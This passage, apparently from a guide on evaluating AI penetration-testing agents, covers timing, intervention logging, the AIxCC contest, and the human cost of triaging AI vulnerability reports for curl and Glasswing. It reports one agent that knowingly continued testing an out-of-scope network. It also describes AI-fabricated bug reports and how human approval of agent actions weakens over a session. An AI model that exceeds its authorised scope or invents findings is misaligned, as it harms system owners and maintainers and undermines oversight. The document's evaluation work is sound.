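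A slow start can mislead too. In *Cybersecurity AI in OT*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report entering CAI, which they develop, in a 48-hour contest on industrial control systems. After two hours CAI had 2,900 points and the leading team had 7,300, but CAI was the first to reach 10,000, after 5.4 hours. Its operators stopped it at hour 24, when it was level with the eventual winner, and it finished sixth. People also fetched the challenges, submitted the answers and gave small hints, which slowed the first hour.

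It is less clear whether serious flaws come early or late. In *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (2026), a study from outside security, panels of AI agents looked for problems in other systems. The number of problems found grew with panel size to the power of about 0.69, so doubling the panel would give about 61% more. Small panels found the most critical problems first. Security may not follow that order, since some serious flaws appear only at the end of a chain, like the five-step one that AISI found on its own platform. A separate discovery curve for serious findings would show whether they come early or late on a given target.

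### Comparisons with human solve times

Many published speed figures compare agents with people on puzzles, and the human times are often rough. Cybench uses first-solve times, the time the fastest team in a competition took to solve each puzzle. For one puzzle, Zhang and colleagues had only an announcement, 4 hours and 52 minutes into the contest, that four teams had solved it. They estimated 52 minutes by assuming that the organisers had released the puzzle at hour 4. The fastest of many teams is also not a typical expert, as Peters (2025) acknowledges in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*. Hack The Box, which runs such contests, instead uses the median participant's time from opening the puzzle to submitting the flag.

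Other reported human times are too long. *AIRTBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on AI models, reports that one challenge took people 41.6 hours on average and models about a minute. The human average for another challenge, which no model solved, is 2,439.9 hours. That is over 100 days of 24 hours each, so it can hardly be working time.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) made a more careful comparison by counting the full time budget for every challenge an agent failed, much as a restricted mean does. The best agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, still earned enough points for second place among the human teams in about four hours of running time.

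Several groups instead report a time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human if a model can complete it at a set success rate. This measures the difficulty of the task rather than the model's speed, and the model may finish in minutes. Petrov and Volkov estimated a horizon of about one hour at 50% success in March 2025. A year later, Lyptus Research put the best models it tested at about three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Mythos Preview has since exceeded what some tests can measure. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it solved all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt.

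These results are good evidence that agents can exploit a flaw quickly once they are working on the right part of a system. They are much weaker evidence about open-ended testing, where there may be no flaw to find and no flag to confirm success. Pesoli and colleagues therefore want developers to publish the time to the first useful finding in an unguided search, along with the number of runs and the cost of the failed ones. Human solve times are also an imperfect guide to which tasks are harder for machines, as the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) notes about Cybench. A team that wants to know how long an agent will take to reach a first finding on the team's own web application will learn more from ten timed runs on a similar test target than from any of these contests.

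## Counting human intervention during a run

An agent may be fast only because someone restarted a frozen tool or told it which page to look at. A team has to log human work during a run as carefully as the agent's to find out how much of a result came from people.

### What to log

The table sorts human work into six kinds, with examples from a test of the online shop.

| Kind of work | Example | How to score it |
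|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Creating two customer accounts before the run | A cost, but not an intervention |
| Restarting a stuck process | Restarting a browser tool that has frozen | Weakness, unless the cause lies outside the agent |
| Supplying a missing step | Telling the agent to log in as a second customer | Weakness |
| Steering toward a target | Sending the agent from the blog to the payment page | Depends on the reason |
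| Approving a risky action | Letting the agent change a test order | Wanted oversight |
| Stopping an unsafe action | Halting a scan of another company's server | The stop is wanted oversight, but the scan is a failure |

Supplying a missing step is the clearest sign of the agent's weakness, because the person has done part of its job. Steering is harder to score because the reason for it matters. An agent that was going in circles needed help, but if the person stepped in because the owner cares more about payments than about the blog, the team left that preference out of the instructions.

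An agent that asks before it changes data is working as intended. Scoring the request as a failure would favour agents that never ask. When a person stops an unsafe action, the agent's attempt belongs in the separate count of out-of-scope actions.

Evaluators should record the cause of each restart. Lovelace and colleagues had to resume their long runs on the Enigma machine from a saved state because each run outlasted a usage window set by the model's provider. Those restarts have no bearing on how well the agent tests. The researchers also exclude crashes of the agent's own software from their statistics on its reasoning, which is sensible for research. A team considering buying the agent should count those crashes, because its staff will have to restart the agent.

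Each log entry should also record the start and end times, who began the exchange, and what the agent did next. *Beyond Automation* used a model to code all 1,131 interventions by its 20 testers in similar detail. Testers told the agent what to do next in 48% of them and pointed out an error in only 40 interventions. Slightly more than half were replies to something the agent had asked or reported. Of the unprompted interventions, 39% restricted or stopped the agent, compared with 7% of the replies. The agent continued on the same path after about two-thirds of all interventions.

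Two experts coded the interventions independently. They agreed well on the kind of intervention (Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance) and less well on whether the agent had changed course (0.71).

The team also has to decide what counts as an intervention, because the definition could change the reported rate by a factor of about ten. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real conversations with coding agents, found that users interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but pushed back on its response after roughly 46% of prompts.

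### Three measures that can disagree

A team can summarise the log in three ways:

interventions per run-hour = interventions / hours of running time

human minutes per confirmed finding = human minutes during the run / confirmed findings

hands-off share = runs completed with no intervention / all runs

In the worked example, expert review confirmed 29 of the agent's findings. If people spent 10 hours supervising the agent, that is about 21 minutes of supervision per confirmed finding (600 minutes / 29).

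The three measures can rank agents differently. Suppose a team runs each of three agents ten times:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total running time | 100 hours | 100 hours | 10 hours |
| Interventions | 200 | 8 | 0 |
| Human minutes spent on them | 200 | 720 | 0 |
| Confirmed findings | 100 | 60 | 5 |
| **Interventions per run-hour** | 2 | 0.08 | 0 |
| **Human minutes per confirmed finding** | 2 | 12 | 0 |
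| **Hands-off share** | 0% | 70% | 100% |

Agent A repeatedly asked for approval, and each request took a minute. Agent B needed help in only three runs, but each time an engineer spent an hour and a half working out what had gone wrong. B looks far more autonomous on the first and third measures, yet it required six times as much human work per finding. Counting interventions without recording how long they took gives a one-minute approval the same weight as a ninety-minute diagnosis.

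Agent C scores perfectly on all three measures because it stops after an hour and finds almost nothing. The measures are therefore only useful alongside recall. It also helps to calculate the hands-off share twice, once counting every human action and once ignoring approvals, so that an agent doesn't get 0% just because it has sensible safety checks.

Some researchers use the number of interventions to decide whether a run succeeded. *APT-Agent* (2026) compared an autonomous agent with a version of PentestGPT that relies on a human operator, and counted any PentestGPT run with more than three interventions as a failure. The autonomous agent succeeded in 84% of its runs and PentestGPT in 19%, though a different limit on interventions might have changed the gap. The limit stops an expert from doing the tool's work, but it also penalises a tool for being used as its designers intended.

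A higher intervention count does not necessarily mean a worse agent. The testers in *Beyond Automation* intervened about seven times an hour on average, and those who intervened more often tended to score higher. The interventions may have raised the scores, but an agent that is making progress also gives its operator more to respond to.

Coding agents show a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code interrupted it in 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%. The share of sessions in which users let it act without any approvals also rose with experience, from roughly 20% to over 40%. Experienced users apparently stopped checking every step and intervened when something needed changing. Their supervision would therefore look closer than new users' if only interruptions were counted, and looser if only approvals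 were.

In Anthropic's sample, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Another 7% of interruptions happened because the user already had enough help to continue alone, and 5% because the user had changed the requirements, neither of which is the agent's fault. When Claude stopped by itself, 12% of the stops were to ask for missing passwords or access, which a team could often have provided during set-up. These were coding sessions, and Claude classified the reasons, so the percentages may not carry over to security work.

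Some accounts give the AI's share of the work instead of counting interventions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort, based on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. In one example from the report, people spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing 1 to 4 hours of agent activity, which is between 1% and 14% of the combined time. The report also gives a count of perhaps four to six critical human decisions per campaign. These figures could all be right, but a security team can't use the percentages to budget staff time without knowing what each is a percentage of.

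Labels such as "fully autonomous" are even less informative about how much help an agent had in a particular test. In *CAI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) place their agent at the highest of four autonomy levels, with full automation from planning to fixing flaws, but they also describe human oversight as part of the design.

### The cost of watching

Suppose a person watches the worked example's run for ten hours and steps in six times, for five minutes each. The interventions take 30 minutes, or about one minute per confirmed finding. But the run takes up ten hours of the person's time, or 21 minutes per finding, because they could not do much else between interventions.

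If someone watched every run from start to finish, the comparison of the three agents would also change. Human time per finding would be 60 minutes for A, 100 for B and 120 for C, and intervention time would hardly matter. The log should therefore have separate totals for time spent acting and time on duty.

A team can reduce the second total by having one person watch several runs at once. With four runs, the ten hours become two and a half hours per run, or about 5 minutes per finding if each run produces as many findings as the example. Some tests on live systems may still need a person's full attention. When ARTEMIS was compared with professionals, researchers monitored it live.

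The person on duty may also miss things. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company tested how people respond to a dangerous one. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

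Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making an automated check the default, and that check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where they had less to lose than on their own systems. Still, the drop over a session is a good reason not to treat a log full of approvals as proof of oversight. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, similarly reports that those who found monitoring more demanding were more likely to agree that they had approved code they did not fully understand.

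Asking reviewers to make a few large decisions may work better than asking them to make many small ones. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. A security team could approve a plan for each part of the shop and let software block anything outside the scope. It could also copy the experiment by occasionally showing the reviewer a fake request to test a forbidden system and recording how often the reviewer refuses. Approving the fake request would do nothing.

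An approval can cause the problem it is supposed to prevent. In *Beyond Automation*, one tester selected the agent's suggestion to test a network outside the scope. The agent later recognised that the network was not in the original authorisation, but continued because the tester had selected it.

### When nobody can step in

The final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025 allowed no human intervention. Seven systems had about 143 hours to find and repair vulnerabilities in open-source software, and each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the code, logs and results in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)*.

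Buttercup, from the security company Trail of Bits, showed no activity after the third of the contest's seven phases, and Theori's RoboDuck showed none after the fourth. They still finished second and third, with 219 and 211 points. The winner, Atlantis, earned points in every phase and scored 393. It was ahead by late in the second phase, but it built most of its lead after those two systems had stopped.

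Other systems had narrower failures. Lacrosse produced over 1,200 crashing inputs for a single vulnerability, then ran out of resources and crashed. A bug in BugBuster's submission software limited its repair score to 14 points, although it came second at proving vulnerabilities. Atlantis was unavailable for every challenge involving one Java project. Building Wireshark, a large network analysis program, filled the disk or memory of some systems.

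Many of the missed points did not require exceptional skill. Zhang, Park and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing under laboratory conditions and found 34 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities. They concluded that a system applying basic techniques reliably would have placed in the top three.

In an ordinary test, somebody would probably have noticed that Buttercup had become inactive and restarted it, which might have taken a few minutes. Unless the team logged the restart, the published result would have shown a system that worked for six days. A fault that a person could fix with a quick restart can waste much of an unattended run, so a team that plans to leave an agent running overnight or over a weekend should first test it under those conditions. Before the final, the contest's organisers held three unscored rounds without human access. These exposed faults that the organisers and competitors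 then fixed, but evidently some faults went undetected.

### What help has added so far

*AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) compared an agent working alone with one guided by a human, using GPT-4o for both. The benchmark has 22 simple exercises and 11 tasks based on published vulnerabilities.

| | Working alone | With a human guide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple exercises | 27% | 59% |
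| Published vulnerabilities | 9% | 73% |
| All 33 tasks | 21% | 64% |

The guide gave the agent one sub-task at a time, such as identifying the services on a machine. The agent worked on it alone, wrote a report and waited for the next sub-task. The guide could also tell the agent when it had made a mistake. On the published vulnerabilities, the unaided agent often failed early because it relied on a scanner's brief description of a service and didn't look closely enough to identify the application. With a guide, it found the weakness in all 11 tasks.

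The setups differed in more than the human's knowledge, because the software also cleared the agent's working memory after each sub-task. This left less irrelevant text for the model to process, and Gioacchini and colleagues think it helped. The success rates are now out of date, since current models are much stronger than GPT-4o, but the result is still a useful warning that the same model can score 64% or 21% on the same tasks.

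A newer comparison seems to show the opposite. Lovelace and colleagues ran an older version of PentestGPT, which needs a human operator, and the current autonomous version on the same three practice machines. The older version solved one machine and completed about half the steps on the other two. The autonomous version solved all three in every run the researchers counted.

The operator's job was to run each command the model proposed and return the output, without choosing actions or correcting mistakes. A simple count would record an intervention at every step, even though the operator contributed no ideas. Because the operator gave no guidance, the result doesn't show that human guidance is useless. The versions also differed in their models, software and memory, so the researchers treat the result as a description of progress and don't attribute it to any one change.

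*Beyond Automation* is a better test of guidance because it used the same model and agent software throughout. On average, testers who worked with the agent made fewer findings and scored lower for severity (15.3 findings and 66 points) than the agent alone (22 findings and 76 points). But most of the testers got into the internal network, which the agent alone never did.

The testers' logs contain a possible explanation. The unaided agent stayed on one application in the outer network and kept finding flaws there. When another agent stalled on the same application, its tester sent it to a different one, and from there it moved into the internal network. In another session, the agent concluded that it had run out of options, but it reached internal machines after the tester told it to search more widely. A third tester accepted a similar conclusion and stopped. There was only one autonomous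 run for comparison, so chance could explain part of the difference. A team that wants to know how far an attacker could get would value such interventions more than a team that wants a long list of flaws.

### Running the same targets three ways

A team can measure how much human help contributes by testing the agent on the same targets with no help, with scripted hints and with unrestricted help. The model, time limit and instructions stay the same, and every run starts from a clean state.

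1. No help: nobody acts during the run. Software blocks actions outside the scope, and a person may end the run if it becomes unsafe, but may not resume it.
2. Scripted hints: the team writes the hints from the answer key in advance. A program gives the next one whenever the agent stops or goes an hour without a new report. For the invoice flaw, the first hint might be to examine the billing section, and the second to check whether the shop verifies who is asking.
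3. Free help: an experienced tester who has not seen the answer key helps in any way they like and logs every minute.

Suppose the results, averaged over several runs, look like this, with the worked example as the free-help result:

| | Confirmed findings | Recall | Human time during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 20 of 45 | 44% | None |
| Scripted hints | 32 of 45 | 71% | None |
| Free help | 29 of 45 | 64% | 10 hours |

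The agent would have made 20 of the 29 findings without anyone's help, so ten hours of supervision added only nine. That is 67 minutes per additional finding, about three times the 21 minutes you get by dividing the ten hours by all 29 findings. Some of the supervision may still be worthwhile as protection against unsafe actions, which the number of findings doesn't measure.

Scripted hints are useful for diagnosing why an agent misses flaws, but recall measured with them does not predict recall on a real system, where nobody has an answer key to write hints from. Suppose the agent found eight of the 12 additional flaws once it knew which section to examine, and the other four once it also knew what kind of weakness to look for. The eight suggest that it searches badly, which a list of entry points might fix. The 13 flaws that it missed even with both hints suggest that it cannot recognise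 or prove them, so better directions would probably not help. The researchers who tested ARTEMIS also used hints to investigate flaws that it had missed.

A team should publish all three results. The result without help shows what the agent can do overnight, but it may understate what a supervised agent would find. Scripted hints are the same for every agent, so they can be used to compare fairly how much direction each one needs. Unrestricted help is closest to how many teams work, but the result depends heavily on the helper. In *Beyond Automation*, the best of the 20 testers with the model scored 135 points and the median was 56.5, although they all had the same agent and the same eight hours. A team should therefore use several helpers. Each helper should work on a target they have not seen, because anyone who has watched a run on it knows where some of the flaws are.

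## The human work of checking what the agent reports

In the worked example, people spent 10 hours supervising the run. Checking the 60 reports afterwards would take about eight times as long. A company's security team has to check the reports if the agent tests the company's own systems, while reports on open-source software go to its maintainers, who are often volunteers.

### Timing each step

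To triage a report, a reviewer reads it, looks for earlier reports of the same flaw, tries to reproduce the problem, judges its effect on security and its severity, and replies to whoever filed it. The time this takes depends on how the report turns out. In the worked example, it might break down like this:

| Step | Real vulnerability | False report | Duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the report | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
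| Look for duplicates | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Reproduce the problem | 20 minutes | 70 minutes | – |
| Judge security effect and severity | 15 minutes | 20 minutes | – |
| Reply | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| **Total** | 1 hour | 2 hours | 15 minutes |

After expert review, the agent had 29 confirmed findings, 25 false reports and 6 duplicates:

29 × 1 + 25 × 2 + 6 × 0.25 = 80.5 hours

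Checking the agent's reports takes 80.5 hours, or 2.8 hours for each of the 29 confirmed findings. False reports account for 50 of those hours. They are slow to reject because failing to reproduce a flaw doesn't prove the report is false. If the invoice page doesn't show another customer's invoice, the reviewer still has to rule out a wrong test account or an outdated copy of the shop. Some false reports are much quicker to reject, such as one about a function that does not exist.

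Reviewers also save time by checking for duplicates before they reproduce the problem. Reproducing it first would add 20 minutes for each duplicate, or two hours for all six.

Nobody knows a report's outcome until someone has checked it, so reviewers have to time every report and sort the times by outcome afterwards. Labels can help with this. Daniel Stenberg, the founder of the data-transfer library curl, explains that its maintainers mark each incoming report ASSESS and later replace that label with a severity or with NONE. The dates of these changes show how long a report took to get a verdict, but not how long anyone worked on it, so the team needs to log working time separately. If three people discuss a report for an hour, that counts as three hours of work.

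The mean is more useful than the median for planning. If nine reports take an hour each to check and the tenth takes 24 hours, the median is one hour, but the mean is 3.3 hours and the team has to spend 33 hours in total.

The log also needs a category for real bugs that have no effect on security. These bugs go through every step of checking and give the team something to fix, but they don't count as confirmed findings. Time spent writing fixes belongs in a separate total.

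Published estimates of checking time are rough. A maintainer of the image-processing software ImageMagick needs 30 minutes to an hour just to read and understand a report, according to a Taiwanese news story, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). In the talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) estimates that the whole assessment takes hours to days per issue. He also quotes an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. The 30 minutes is an assumption, and the company sells security products, but even at three minutes per finding the review would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

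Replying can take longer than the time listed in the table. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios that many people who now file reports can't answer a maintainer's follow-up questions (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026). The maintainer then has to work out the answers alone.

### What happened to curl

Until 2026, curl paid outsiders for reports of real vulnerabilities. Language models made it easy to produce a convincing report of a vulnerability that didn't exist. One report that Stenberg shows describes a faulty function, a debugging session and a crash, all invented by the AI. In a January 2026 post about ending the payments, Stenberg wrote that the team had confirmed more than 15% of reports in earlier years but fewer than 5% in 2025.

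At the worked example's rates, and ignoring duplicates, a drop in the share of reports confirmed from 15% to 5% would raise the checking time per confirmed finding from about 12 hours to 39. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (February 2026) attributes the end of curl's bounty to a surge of AI-generated reports, each taking hours to validate. The project stopped paying on February 1.

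The reports soon came back, and this time most were good. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, dates the change to around March. By late May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Halfway through a release cycle, the team had already confirmed twelve vulnerabilities, a record for the project. No vulnerability found in the last few years was worse than medium severity.

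Stenberg was spending almost every working day on these reports. Each one could involve verifying the claim, writing a patch, finding out when the bug first appeared, drafting a public advisory and corresponding with the person who reported it. Stenberg's wife voiced concern about the long hours, and Stenberg worried about the other maintainers.

Better precision did not end the overload, because the number of reports grew and real flaws also take time to fix. Suppose a project receives 4 reports a week and 5% are real. Checking takes 2 hours for a false report and 1 hour for a real one, and each real flaw then needs 6 hours for the patch and advisory. The total is 9 hours a week. If the project later receives 8 reports a week and 25% are real, the total rises to 26 hours. Precision is five times higher, but the workload has almost tripled. The project fixes ten times as many real flaws,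 which is good for its users, but its maintainers have no more time than before.

In May, curl also received the results of a scan with Claude Mythos Preview. The model analysed 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Several members of the security team spent a number of hours checking the five and accepted one, which they rated low severity. Three others described limitations that curl's documentation already mentioned, and the last was a bug but not a vulnerability. Epoch AI counted all four rejected reports as false positives, whereas Stenberg counted three.

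The model also reported about twenty bugs that it did not classify as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them. The model was therefore better at finding faulty code than at judging whether the fault affected security. Five reports from one scan are too few to measure either ability. Other AI tools had also already scanned curl and prompted 200 to 300 bug fixes, so the easier flaws were probably gone.

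A larger batch in November showed the same pattern. Curl had joined OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans open-source projects at their request, and one email announced 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' initial verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
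| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The batch was 91% accurate if any real bug counts and 11% accurate if only vulnerabilities count. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of curl's vulnerability reports turned out to be ordinary bugs. That share is not quite comparable with the batch's share of ordinary bugs, because curl has gradually raised its threshold for calling a flaw a vulnerability, so some of the batch's 36 ordinary bugs might have qualified a year earlier.

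Many of the reports included a proposed patch, but for most of those, someone still had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still pending when Stenberg wrote about the batch. He suggested that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial. Yet the year's reports as a whole had been valuable. By then curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, while its total over nearly thirty years was 188 in May.

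### Checking reports before sending them

Whoever runs the agent can do some of the triage before the maintainers see any findings. GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, tried this in a pilot called Codename MDASH. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that an AI model produced thousands of findings, but the maintainers of six open-source projects received only 99 of them, as private reports that people had already checked.

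商傳媒 reports that a Microsoft model scanned the code and GitHub's security lab removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed by hand that the problems were real and worked out fixes before anyone contacted the maintainers. By November 15, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and released 14 of the fixes.

The filter saved the maintainers a great deal of reading. At the ImageMagick maintainer's pace, 2,000 raw findings would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours to read and understand, while 99 reports would take about 50 to 100. But some of the work moved to Microsoft. The researchers spent about two days per project on manual checks, or 12 days for all six. That is about one hour per report sent if one person did the checking, or about seven hours if all seven worked full time. A company that tests its own code has to do both the filtering and the fixing, so it benefits only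 if the filter reduces the total work.

A filter can also reject real flaws. The only way to find out how many is to have someone recheck a random sample of the findings it rejected.

Anthropic has attempted the same thing on a much larger scale. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview to search important software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May 22, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities in those projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical.

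All 1,752 checked findings came from those the model rated most serious, and Anthropic does not say it chose them at random. The 90.6% is therefore weak evidence about the 16,817 findings with lower ratings. Anthropic also estimated that the scan had found nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities, assuming that the unchecked findings in the top group would be confirmed at the same rate as the checked ones.

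Anthropic's "true positive rate" is also a looser measure than precision as defined here. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) defines it as the share of findings reviewed by the outside firms that those firms confirmed as real, including duplicates and flaws that the maintainers decline to fix. Counting duplicates that way in the worked example would give 35/60, or 58%, instead of 54%. Different people also decide which findings count. A security firm can confirm that a problem is real, but only the maintainers can say what their software is supposed to withstand. Maintainers of the JavaScript library Lodash close around 95% of the vulnerability reports they receive, many of which include a working proof of concept, according to Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*.

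By May 22, Anthropic had also sent maintainers 1,129 Glasswing reports without checking them first, at the maintainers' request. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes a total of 1,596 disclosed vulnerabilities on the same date. If both counts cover the same reports, about 71% were sent unchecked. Other maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

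Patches have been slow to appear. In May, Anthropic knew of 97 patches for the 1,596 disclosed vulnerabilities, or 6%. It pointed out that many reports were recent, that some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and that maintainers were overloaded. The recency of the reports has since become a weaker explanation. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in November the security company VulnCheck counted 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that had been reported to maintainers, which means about 4% were marked as fixed.

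VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, a share of 0.6%. That comparison is unfair to the maintainers, who can't fix flaws nobody has told them about. The true number of fixes is probably higher than 217. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) notes that in September, Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched findings while its ledger listed only 202. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger also leaves out flaws that partners find and quietly fix in their own products.

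VulnCheck's reading of the duplicates is doubtful too. The ledger had 2 duplicates in September and 1,670 in November, which VulnCheck took as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. But Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that matches another of its own. Anthropic had failed to recognise many of these before reporting them, and it later lowered its count of reported findings as a result. Maintainers had therefore received some flaws from Anthropic more than once, which a search for duplicates before reporting would have prevented.

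Trail of Bits, the security company that built Buttercup, has a better record of fixes in its own AI-assisted project than Glasswing has. It has reported 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases. Projects have merged fixes for 466 of them (23%), and fixes for another 213 are awaiting a decision. The total includes reports closed during triage, so the share of real bugs with a merged fix may be higher. Supplying fixes may partly explain the difference, but the two programmes cover different projects and count different things, so the comparison is only suggestive.

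### How a backlog gets out of hand

Suppose a team can check 50 reports a week. At the worked example's average of 1.34 hours per report, that takes 67 hours, which is nearly two full-time reviewers' work. If the number of reports arriving each week rises from 40 to 48, the team still has enough capacity on average, but each report takes much longer to get a verdict.

The simplest model in queueing theory, known as M/M/1, shows why. It treats the team as a single reviewer who takes reports in order, and it assumes that they arrive at random and vary widely in how long they take. The average time from a report's arrival to its verdict is then

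time to verdict = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With 40 reports a week, the process takes 1/(50 − 40) = 0.1 weeks, or half a working day. With 48 reports, 20% more, it takes 1/(50 − 48) = 0.5 weeks, which is five times as long.

| Reports arriving each week | Average time to verdict | Average number of reports waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 working days | 1 |
| 40 | 0.5 working days | 4 |
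| 45 | 1 working day | 9 |
| 48 | 2.5 working days | 24 |
| 49 | 5 working days | 49 |
| 50 or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

The delay comes from weeks when the team falls behind. A team with plenty of spare time soon catches up, but one that is 96% busy can check only two extra reports a week, so it may still be behind when the next bad week arrives. If more than 50 reports arrive each week, the team never catches up. At 55, the backlog grows by about 5 a week and reaches 260 after a year, when a new report would wait more than five weeks to be checked.

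For the same reason, a small improvement can greatly shorten the time to a verdict. If a filter removed 3 of the 48 weekly reports, the average would fall from 2.5 working days to one. Checking 53 reports a week instead of 50 would have the same effect.

Agents often deliver reports in batches, which the model does not account for. If 45 reports arrive at once and the team has no other work, it finishes each report an average of 2.3 working days after arrival, and the last after four and a half. If 40 other reports keep arriving each week, the team can handle only 10 extra per week, so clearing the batch takes about four and a half weeks. Stenberg entered the 45 reports from OSS Scanner into curl's tracker over several days to soften the impact on the team, which makes the work feel more manageable but doesn't reduce it.

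Smaller projects are even more easily overwhelmed by reports. Robinson estimated in Axios that a popular open-source project used to get two or three reports a week. Some now get hundreds at a time. If a project normally receives three reports a week and can check five, it can check only two a week from a batch of 200, which would take 100 weeks to clear.

Checking the most serious reports first would limit the harm done by a backlog if the severity ratings were reliable, but agents' ratings often aren't. Among Glasswing findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. When nine in ten reports are rated high or critical, sorting by that rating hardly changes the order. It would probably be better to have a person quickly estimate each report's severity before anyone checks it fully.

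### When tired reviewers dismiss real findings

A team that can't keep up may check each report less carefully. Stenberg describes the burnout of saying "This isn't real" many times a day. If nearly every report is false, reviewers come to expect the next one to be false too, and they are likely to give a real finding less attention than it needs.

Experiments on visual search show how strong this effect can be. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on baggage screening. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30% and gave up on each image sooner.

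Doctors show a similar pattern with automatic warnings. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (2017), Ancker and colleagues found that primary care clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder during a patient's visit, and less likely still when reminders were repeated. But the clinicians did not become steadily less responsive to newly introduced alerts over time. The number and repetition of alerts therefore seem to matter more than how long someone has been dealing with them.

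Neither study involved vulnerability reports. A reviewer who spends an hour reproducing a flaw may be less prone to this kind of error than a person who glances at an image. The first few minutes of triage, when the reviewer decides whether to spend that hour, are more like the experiments. Anthropic's test of permission requests is consistent with the experiments, since people who had already handled 50 or more requests were less likely to refuse a dangerous command.

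On a live system, a real finding that reviewers mistakenly reject looks like an error by the agent. If tired reviewers dismiss 6 of the 29 real findings in the worked example, measured precision falls from 54% to 43% (23/54), and checking time per confirmed finding rises from 2.8 hours to 3.5. The team might conclude that the agent isn't worth running, while six real flaws stay open. Reviewers could also come to trust the agent less and dismiss more of its findings.

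A team can estimate how many real flaws its reviewers wrongly dismiss by having a second person recheck a random sample of the rejected reports without seeing the first verdict. If there are 100 rejections and 2 of the 25 sampled turn out to be real, the best estimate is about 8 wrong dismissals in total. A sample that small leaves a wide margin of error, but the recheck is still useful if it finds even one serious flaw.

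The team can also slip reports of known vulnerabilities into the queue and count how many the reviewers wrongly reject. If they reject 4 of 20, the estimated error rate is 20%, though the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 44%. The team would need several months of results to learn whether reviewers do worse late in the day or when the backlog is long. Planted reports take time to check, so an overloaded team has time for only a few.

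Reports whose correct verdicts the team already knows may also improve the reviewing. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed fewer targets after short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback. A security team could begin each session with a few of these reports, about half of them real, and tell the reviewer the correct verdict after each one.

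## When a noisy agent costs more than it gives

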